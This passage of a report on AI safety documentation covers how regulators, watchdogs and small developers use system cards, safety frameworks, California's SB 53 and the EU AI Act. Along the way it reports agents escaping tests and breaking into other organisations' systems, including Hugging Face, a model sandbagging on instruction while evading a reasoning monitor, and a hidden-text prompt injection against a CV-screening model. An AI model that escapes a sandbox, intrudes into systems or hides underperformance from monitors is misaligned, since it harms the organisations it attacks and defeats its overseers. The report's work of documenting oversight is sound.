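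At first the Commission didn't name the recipients of its information requests. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own. Its testing partner Irregular had set up a test incorrectly, giving Claude real internet access instead of a simulated environment, and Claude entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office turned to formal requests because it considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient.

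Virkkunen told the news agencies that warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be a form of marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is a reasonable challenge to reports in which developers describe severe risks and then explain why they are releasing the model anyway. The Code of Practice requires that explanation, and a regulator can test whether it is sound.

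The AI Office sent more specific questions to both companies on 6 November. Virkkunen explained why to reporters in Lisbon, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business paper ECO. She said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe and which models were involved. She admitted that officials had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission receives fuller incident reports than any American state, but it was asking much the same question as Bonta's office.

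An incident report covers a single event. A set of reports shows a pattern only if it is complete and describes events in comparable terms, and an official can't tell from the reports whether any are missing. A periodic list of every loss of control, including harmless ones, would help more, and would also let a regulator see whether such events are becoming more frequent as models improve.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, but possibly not until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing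 the replies. The decision whether to open proceedings is partly political, because President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Testing a model instead of reading about it

Regulators don't have to rely on developers' own accounts if a public body can test the models. Britain and the United States both announced government testing institutes in November 2023, but neither government gave its institute the power to fine developers or order them to hand over models, so the institutes work by agreement. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. In 2025 the American institute became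 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one became the AI Security Institute.

Staff at such an institute can repeat a developer's test, which most readers of a system card can't do. But a developer that finds the results inconvenient could decline the next test. Testing a model before release also wouldn't necessarily reveal how safely the company runs its own experiments. At OpenAI, the problem lay in the sandbox and monitoring as well as the models. Finding such weaknesses requires inspecting the company's systems.

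The EU combines some of these approaches. Virkkunen told ECO that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them, and the AI Office asked the companies how they had done this. The office can also consult a panel of independent scientists that includes Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. According to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October and raised the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations.

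Outside testers also advise legislators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations told Congress that many frontier developers mostly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain the models with prompt instructions. A legislator with no technical staff can follow this testimony more easily than a system card, and can ask the witnesses questions.

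### Capacity and legal definitions

The Hugging Face case could suggest that a regulator's staff and expertise matter less than the wording of its laws. Even with a thousand engineers, Cal OES would have had no right to an incident report from OpenAI. Senator Scott Wiener has a similar view and, Pho reports, regards the veto of his stricter bill, SB 1047, as a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

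The European inquiry may also depend on whether the AI Act, which has an exemption for research, covers these incidents. Lawyers disagree about this, Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and some argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. KultureGeek describes another reading based on Article 55 of the Act, under which providers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

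The choice between these readings affects which documents the Commission can demand. If the Act applies only after an escape, officials can ask about the breach and its effects in Europe. If it covers the model's development, they can also ask how the company prepared the test, which safeguards it removed and what warnings it had. This additional information would be more useful for preventing another incident.

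Yet definitions don't explain most of what happened after July. California went to court without using SB 53, and fifteen states without their own frontier AI laws wrote to OpenAI. The EU defines a reportable incident much more broadly than California does, and companies filed reports, but Virkkunen still couldn't say how many incidents there had been. In both places, the main obstacle was getting a complete and detailed account from the company, which takes people who can read the answers, notice what is missing and keep asking.

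Bonta's complaint names eight state lawyers besides him, and many smaller states would struggle to assign that many to one company. Iowa and its partners avoided this problem by writing a joint letter. On 9 November, ten weeks after sending its first requests, even the AI Office was still analysing the replies. This may reflect a shortage of staff or the difficulty of the material, but companies can release several new models in that time.

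A wider definition would have given the state a report earlier, and more staff would have helped it assess one. Neither would have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the attack, because the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

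## How watchdogs, researchers and journalists use the documentation

Watchdogs, researchers and journalists can't order a developer to hand over information, as a regulator can. They work from what it has already published, and need someone with more power, such as an attorney general or a legislator, to take up what they find. A common method is to pick a commitment from a company's safety framework and look in the next model's system card for signs that the company kept it. If they find none, they publish the mismatch, and reporters ask the company to explain.

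The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has done this to OpenAI repeatedly. In June 2025 it and another watchdog published a long report on the company's past, drawing on hundreds of sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). OpenAI's safety promises were voluntary then. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise may now be illegal.

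### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two danger levels, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced that this was the first model OpenAI would treat as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. The model had succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor.

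A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections under the framework. One is that if OpenAI uses the model heavily inside the company, it must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model deceives its developers or works against their intentions. Before the dispute, an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered them and didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

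In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

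Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

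OpenAI's own test results contain evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency", which sounds very much like the ability it said the model lacked. But the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular. Outsiders can't settle the question from these results because they don't know how much autonomy would have been enough.

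The legal question is whether OpenAI explained its rule or changed it, since SB 53's duty to publish and justify a new version covers only material changes. OpenAI had nothing to publish if the autonomy condition was always part of the rule, but if the condition was new, the company had loosened the rule in the system card of the model it applied to. Ambiguity seems a weak defence because OpenAI wrote the rule and chose when to clarify it, though an unclear sentence doesn't show that anyone meant to evade the rule.

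Disputes over wording are also hard to report. Fortune revised its story the same day, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to show that the company disputed the allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The same promise after the Hugging Face incident

The February dispute left OpenAI's interpretation on the public record, which became useful in July, when its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Under OpenAI's interpretation, a model with both long-range autonomy and High cyber ability needed safeguards.

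Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that some experts thought the models had gone beyond the High level. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models fitted this definition. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

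Johnston also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after completing its review.

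Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI wrote that it had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident and strengthened them again when it realised that Astra might be Critical. It paused work that didn't comply and used tools to monitor all internal use of Astra for signs of misalignment.

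The Midas Project had said in February that safeguards like these were missing. OpenAI attributes them to the incident and to Astra's abilities, and there is no public evidence that the complaint made a difference.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said it explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also introduces risk tiers from 1 to 3.

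In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category. The Hugging Face incident had just made that concern urgent. Johnston argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

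OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It didn't explain why it had left out the tiers.

The complaint is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had not promised a tier for every risk in every system card. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", so a missing tier in a system card isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation and described most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

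But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it did so for Astra, it had at least some tiers it could have published. The risk summary that SB 53 requires for each new model is also poor if it omits the company's own conclusion on a risk.

A patient reader can work out the missing tier for two of the four risks. The description of Tier 3 for cyberattacks nearly matches the definition of Critical, the level OpenAI gave Astra. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give meaningful help to novices, which is also the test for the High rating Astra received.

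Loss of control is harder. Tier 2 describes a model that performs roughly as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI published evidence on evasion. When its testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In another test, Astra attacked a decoy server as instructed, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught it every time.

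Specialists could use these results to argue for or against placing Astra in Tier 2. Most journalists would struggle to find the evidence, let alone judge it. If OpenAI had published a tier, journalists could have reported it and specialists could have challenged it. OpenAI updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, after the complaint, but didn't mention any tiers in its log of changes.

### What made the documents checkable

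Both complaints were possible because OpenAI's documents were specific. The Preparedness Framework linked a named rating to a named consequence, and OpenAI publicly announced the rating. The governance framework had a numbered scale, so anyone could search a system card for it. Neither complaint required access to the model or knowledge of computer security.

Outsiders couldn't check much beyond that, because they didn't know which safeguards OpenAI was using internally in February or whether those safeguards worked. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on cyber safeguards and withheld details that might help attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but readers then have to trust the company on the point in dispute.

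Publishing a second framework also made it harder to know which promises are legally binding. OpenAI named the governance framework as its official framework under SB 53. In July, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledges to halt development at the Critical level. In the governance framework, it promises not to release a model with unacceptable risks until it has reduced them, but does not explicitly pledge to stop developing it. A watchdog could show that OpenAI had broken the stricter pledge to halt development and still have no claim under SB 53, unless the company had also misled the public about its compliance.

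### Complaints that only the state can pursue

SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue when a company violates its framework, so the Midas Project can't go to court itself. The attorney general doesn't have to say whether he is investigating, so a watchdog may never learn whether he rejected its complaint, ignored it or is still working on it. By early December, no public enforcement under SB 53 had followed either complaint, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on other laws.

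This also leaves the law's meaning unsettled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted in December 2025 that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A year later, no court has decided whether an ambiguous sentence binds the company that wrote it, or whether "where appropriate and practicable" excuses a missing rating. A private lawsuit could have answered these questions and let the watchdog demand internal documents.

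There are arguments for having a single enforcer, as the legislature chose. If anyone could sue over a loosely worded promise, developers would have even more reason to write frameworks that promise nothing, and competitors could use the courts to harass each other. A single enforcer can also interpret the law consistently. But these benefits depend on the enforcer telling people how he interprets it, which he hasn't yet done. Requiring him to respond publicly to complaints by a deadline would probably cost the state little, and developers and watchdogs would learn what the law requires.

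### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British lawmakers

A watchdog can also take its case to legislators. Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the activist group PauseAI, compares two of these commitments with what Google did a year later. The first was to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". The second was to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

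On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free, without a safety report. A Google product head told TechCrunch there was no report because the release was "experimental". Google then avoided Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. On 16 April it published a six-page model card that didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

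PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of the commitment on risk assessment, since Google had promised to assess the model before release but not to publish the assessment by then. It considered the other commitment explicitly broken, because Google hadn't said whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. The group announced a protest in London for 30 June and expected more than 100 people. Google published a longer report in late June.

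In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of the tests.

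Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that it was meeting its commitments. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which Google had declined to confirm in April. This answered the campaign's simplest question, five months after the model's release and in a statement to a journalist. Nolan doesn't report that Google accepted any of the three demands.

The lawmakers may have asked for so little because they had no law to enforce. Under SB 53, a three-week delay would probably be illegal in California today, but Google could still describe its outside testers in one sentence.

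Like Google, Meta and OpenAI published little that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, Nolan wrote, and OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Campaigners picked one company and one model, which gave reporters a simple story. Watchdogs with only a few staff have to limit their targets like this, so a developer's chance of getting a complaint depends partly on how famous its model is.

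### Groups that score companies

Other organisations read documents from across the industry and publish ratings, so that readers don't have to open a system card. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents, research, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

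| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies got their best grades for sharing information. No company got above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. A company can therefore be fairly open about a poor plan, which the overall grade alone doesn't show.

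The index ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment for its broad testing and its work with outside evaluators. Weeks later, the company announced that its models had broken out of a test. The graders could see which tests OpenAI reported but not how securely it ran them. They had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely.

The experts chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views and interests. Companies are judged partly on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

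SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks that developers had published by late 2025. Its researchers gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't entirely due to standards that no AI company could meet.

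Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". They all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's governance framework, published after this study, uses a similar phrase, "where appropriate and practicable".

SaferAI published a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores, so companies and rival researchers can check and dispute them. This makes its ratings much easier to verify than the institute's grades, though few people will read all 780 explanations. The researchers warn that scoring involves judgement, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company's conduct may differ from its documents.

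Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores companies item by item. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquires its training data. It quotes the relevant sentence from a system card, which lists public information, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. A reader who might have found that sentence informative can see from the score how little it discloses.

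Ratings may also push companies to disclose more. Developers satisfied an average of 37 of the Stanford index's 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Some of this improvement may come from companies learning what the index measures, and a higher transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safer.

### Few groups and limited access

Rating AI companies takes a lot of work, and nobody has to pay for it. It mostly benefits members of the public who will never buy a report, so it largely depends on nonprofits and universities. The ratings also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published a new framework five months after SaferAI's study and was rewriting its older framework by August.

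The same few organisations keep appearing. Encode's general counsel backed the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework in February, and Encode's president sits on the seven-member panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. This is not improper, but a journalist who cites both as independent critics may be citing one organisation twice.

Watchdogs, researchers and journalists can't routinely see the evidence behind a system card. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI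 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise.

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, for example, a team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports, on questions such as whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developers and whether anyone would notice if it tried. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers, and it may explain how a refusal or redaction limits its conclusions.

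This is far more than the Midas Project had to work with. Readers will still have to accept some conclusions without the evidence, but they should know which ones. A watchdog could use the reports in its next complaint, because they may cover what a company did internally as well as what it wrote.

### Civil-rights and consumer groups

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group focused on technology, commented on the draft of the expert report that later shaped SB 53. It argued that summaries that only call a model's risk "low" or "medium" have limited value, and that developers should publish enough detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat their tests. It also warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that create no accountability.

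The Astra card has almost the reverse of the problem the Center described. OpenAI published many results on the model's ability to evade monitoring but no rating for loss of control. Researchers can use the results, but a journalist or a legislator's assistant would find a rating easier to use. A developer that wants to serve all these readers should publish both results and ratings.

These groups often care about whether a system discriminates against job applicants, leaks personal data or harms children. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of these concerns, but developers sometimes cover them voluntarily. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations with users under 18, including ones about self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reported that it scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas. But OpenAI chose especially difficult examples, and it warns that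 the scores don't estimate how often these problems occur in normal use. A children's charity could use the results to see that Astra is an improvement, but not to estimate how many teenagers might still get a harmful answer.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers these concerns better than the state laws do because it includes user privacy, the handling of serious incidents and other current harms. Governments have also used other laws. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice.

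Some of the largest coalitions have hardly used safety documents. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the consumer group Public Citizen objects to OpenAI's corporate structure and its plan for the nonprofit's stake in the business. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to reopen the deal that let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring. Economic Security Project (2026), the group behind the request, cited new evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

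In September another coalition, Not For Private Gain (2026), compared the restructuring agreements with what OpenAI had done since. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a warning sign that the nonprofit might not be overseeing the company as independently as the agreements intended. The Midas Project used the same method with a different promise, but Not For Private Gain's approach may have better prospects. Bonta's office itself made the restructuring deal with OpenAI, so he can question the company without first needing a court to decide whether a safety framework is binding.

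## How small developers use the documentation

A small company that builds a product on someone else's model reads the system card to judge whether the model suits the product and what could go wrong, while watchdogs read it to check up on the company that wrote it. Laws such as SB 53 don't require the small company to publish safety documents of its own, so it mostly reads what others publish. It can't fine anyone, but it can choose another supplier, and it controls its own product.

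A four-person company that sells software for sorting job applications has to choose a model, decide which uses to block, add safeguards, and tell customers and regulators how the product works. Researchers seldom study companies this small separately. They usually study "developers" or "consumers" of models, who may be students, founders or engineers at a bank, so their findings apply only roughly to small firms.

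### Choosing a model

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 95 people who had used models from Hugging Face in their own software, and 50 who had published models there. The table shows the share of each group that called each kind of information critical when choosing a model.

| Information | People who use models | People who publish models |
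|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40% | 51% |
| Documentation | 38% | 48% |
| Licence | 35% | 49% |
| Benchmark results | 26% | 22% |
| Which older model it derives from | 25% | 49% |
| Example code | 22% | 10% |
| Task label | 19% | 32% |
| Download statistics | 14% | 22% |
| Known organisation | 13% | 10% |
| Likes | 8% | 2% |

None of the survey's ten items is a safety test, so it can't show how much builders care about safety tests. Only about one in twenty invited users replied.

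The users complained that documentation was incomplete or unclear, so they compared several websites, tested models themselves and looked at what other people said. The recruitment company could cheaply test three models by running a few hundred old applications through them and checking the results by hand. This would probably be a better measure of how well the models read CVs than the general benchmarks in a system card, though it would miss rare failures.

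Comparing the cards themselves is harder because developers organise them differently. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Blueprints of Trust*, a proposal from the software company Red Hat, that this confuses buyers who want to compare products. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers test results and their context in one place, with a short view for most readers and a detailed one for researchers. People who tried it said it saved time, but its designers haven't yet tested it systematically.

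### Blocking uses, adding safeguards and informing customers

A list of prohibited uses may be the most useful passage for the recruitment company. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an anonymised model card that rules out "assessing individuals, such as for employment, education, or credit". The four founders could stop reading there and look for another model. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, found that only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, while more than 90% described the model's architecture.

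Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider known limitations and biases perhaps the most actionable part of a system card for choosing safeguards, because they show where to add a filter or have a person check the output. This is a vendor's judgement, not a finding about users, but it seems right. Anthropic's cards cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. A job applicant could write in white text on a white page that the model should rank her first. If a card shows that such attacks often work, the company using the model can strip hidden text from CVs first.

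These results describe the model as released and may no longer hold if the company fine-tunes it on its own data. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content.

Tests for catastrophic misuse rarely affect these decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A virology score doesn't help a company choose a model for sorting CVs. If the company uses the model over the internet, the model's developer can also run the filters that block dangerous questions.

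Some small firms need these results. A start-up that makes laboratory software may find that the developer's biology filters block its legitimate work. A firm whose product lets a model send emails or move files on its own should care whether the model evades monitoring. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it independently also has to supply the filters.

Customers will want to know how accurate the finished product is, but a system card doesn't include this because the model's developer never tested the product. One developer told Tang and colleagues that his documentation advises users to check the model's performance again in their own application. This is sound advice, but it leaves the testing to the firm that builds the product, which may have only four employees.

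### Documentation for open-weight models

A small company could download an open-weight model, whose trained weights the developer has published, instead of paying for access to one. It would then depend heavily on the model card that comes with it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each card for safety terms, using risk categories from the US standards agency NIST, and checked for a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

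Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 425 stated a licence. Safety-specific information appeared for 376, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Terms related to information security appeared in 288 cards, and terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256. Terms for harmful bias, which the recruitment company would care most about, appeared in 183.

The amount of safety language depended mainly on who made the model. Meta and Google used many safety terms in their model cards, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related terms. A small firm therefore can't assume that a popular model has thorough safety documentation.

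A keyword count is a crude measure, because a card that only mentions a risk can score as well as one that reports a careful test. Chae and colleagues criticize cards that warn a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. They also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped a model's behaviour, for instance by generating its training data, so a builder can't tell where the model's tendencies to refuse or answer came from.

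Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Most Qwen models come with a permissive licence that doesn't include the policy's restrictions. A builder who reads only the card and the licence could break the policy without knowing it exists, although it is doubtful whether Alibaba could enforce it.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the most popular tenth with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to code and research papers. Wu and colleagues measured documentation in general, while Chae and colleagues counted safety language among models that were already popular. This result and the earlier finding on downloads could both be true if users reward developers for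 explaining how to run a model but not for explaining its risks. Neither study shows that better cards cause downloads, since a well-known laboratory may write longer cards and attract more users anyway.

### How developers write and read model cards

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who document generative AI models on open platforms, including university researchers, hobbyists and company staff. Several didn't much like reading documentation themselves. One objected to having to read "a very long page" and preferred to experiment. Another said that people who use his models often skip the model card and ask him questions on Discord.

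The interviewees had little reason to write careful risk sections. Two said users hardly responded when their teams documented bias and limitations. A start-up developer thought it was technically possible to measure bias and false answers, but his company put efficiency first because it was easier to market. Another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. A third felt no need to report bias because the training data was public, and assumed someone else might be testing for it.

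Money and staff made a difference. A developer with one of the more detailed risk sections said his organisation's ethics team had helped write it and had tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content. An academic developer without such a team said people who build models often don't know where to start with safety testing. He could only warn users in general terms that the model might make things up.

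*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar imbalance in ten model cards, including five that earlier researchers had praised as examples. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results. None explained how the developer protected the model from outside attacks or protected the privacy of people in the data. A company that handles CVs would need to know both.

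The interviews suggest a vicious circle in which readers skip the risk sections and writers then put less effort into them. But the 17 people interviewed came from open-source communities and may not represent companies with paying customers. The recruitment company could lose contracts if it overlooked a warning, so it has more reason to read carefully than a hobbyist does.

### The European right to information

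The EU's AI Act entitles firms that build on a general-purpose model to certain information from its provider, even if the provider hasn't published it. The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, requires signatories to publish contact details for requests. They must also give downstream firms the documentation intended for them and answer further questions, normally within 14 days. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's relevant capabilities and limits or for complying with the Act, and providers can still protect trade secrets.

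Because most open-source models are exempt from this duty, a firm that downloads one may get only what is on the public page.

Even a complete reply from the company that made a model may be too general for a developer building on it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and the firm that puts it on the market must show that it meets the requirements, even if another company made the model. That firm is entitled only to high-level information about the model and its data, not to the fuller account of training methods and design choices that regulators can demand.

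Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into questions that a builder must answer. A firm can answer some of them by testing, for instance by removing items from a CV to see how the score changes. Others, such as whether the firm can see how the model computes its part of the score, require the supplier's cooperation. Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to settle such matters by contract. The Act also encourages the AI Office to recommend standard terms, but the office hadn't published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Banks can hire lawyers to negotiate their own terms, but a four-person firm probably has to accept whatever the supplier offers.

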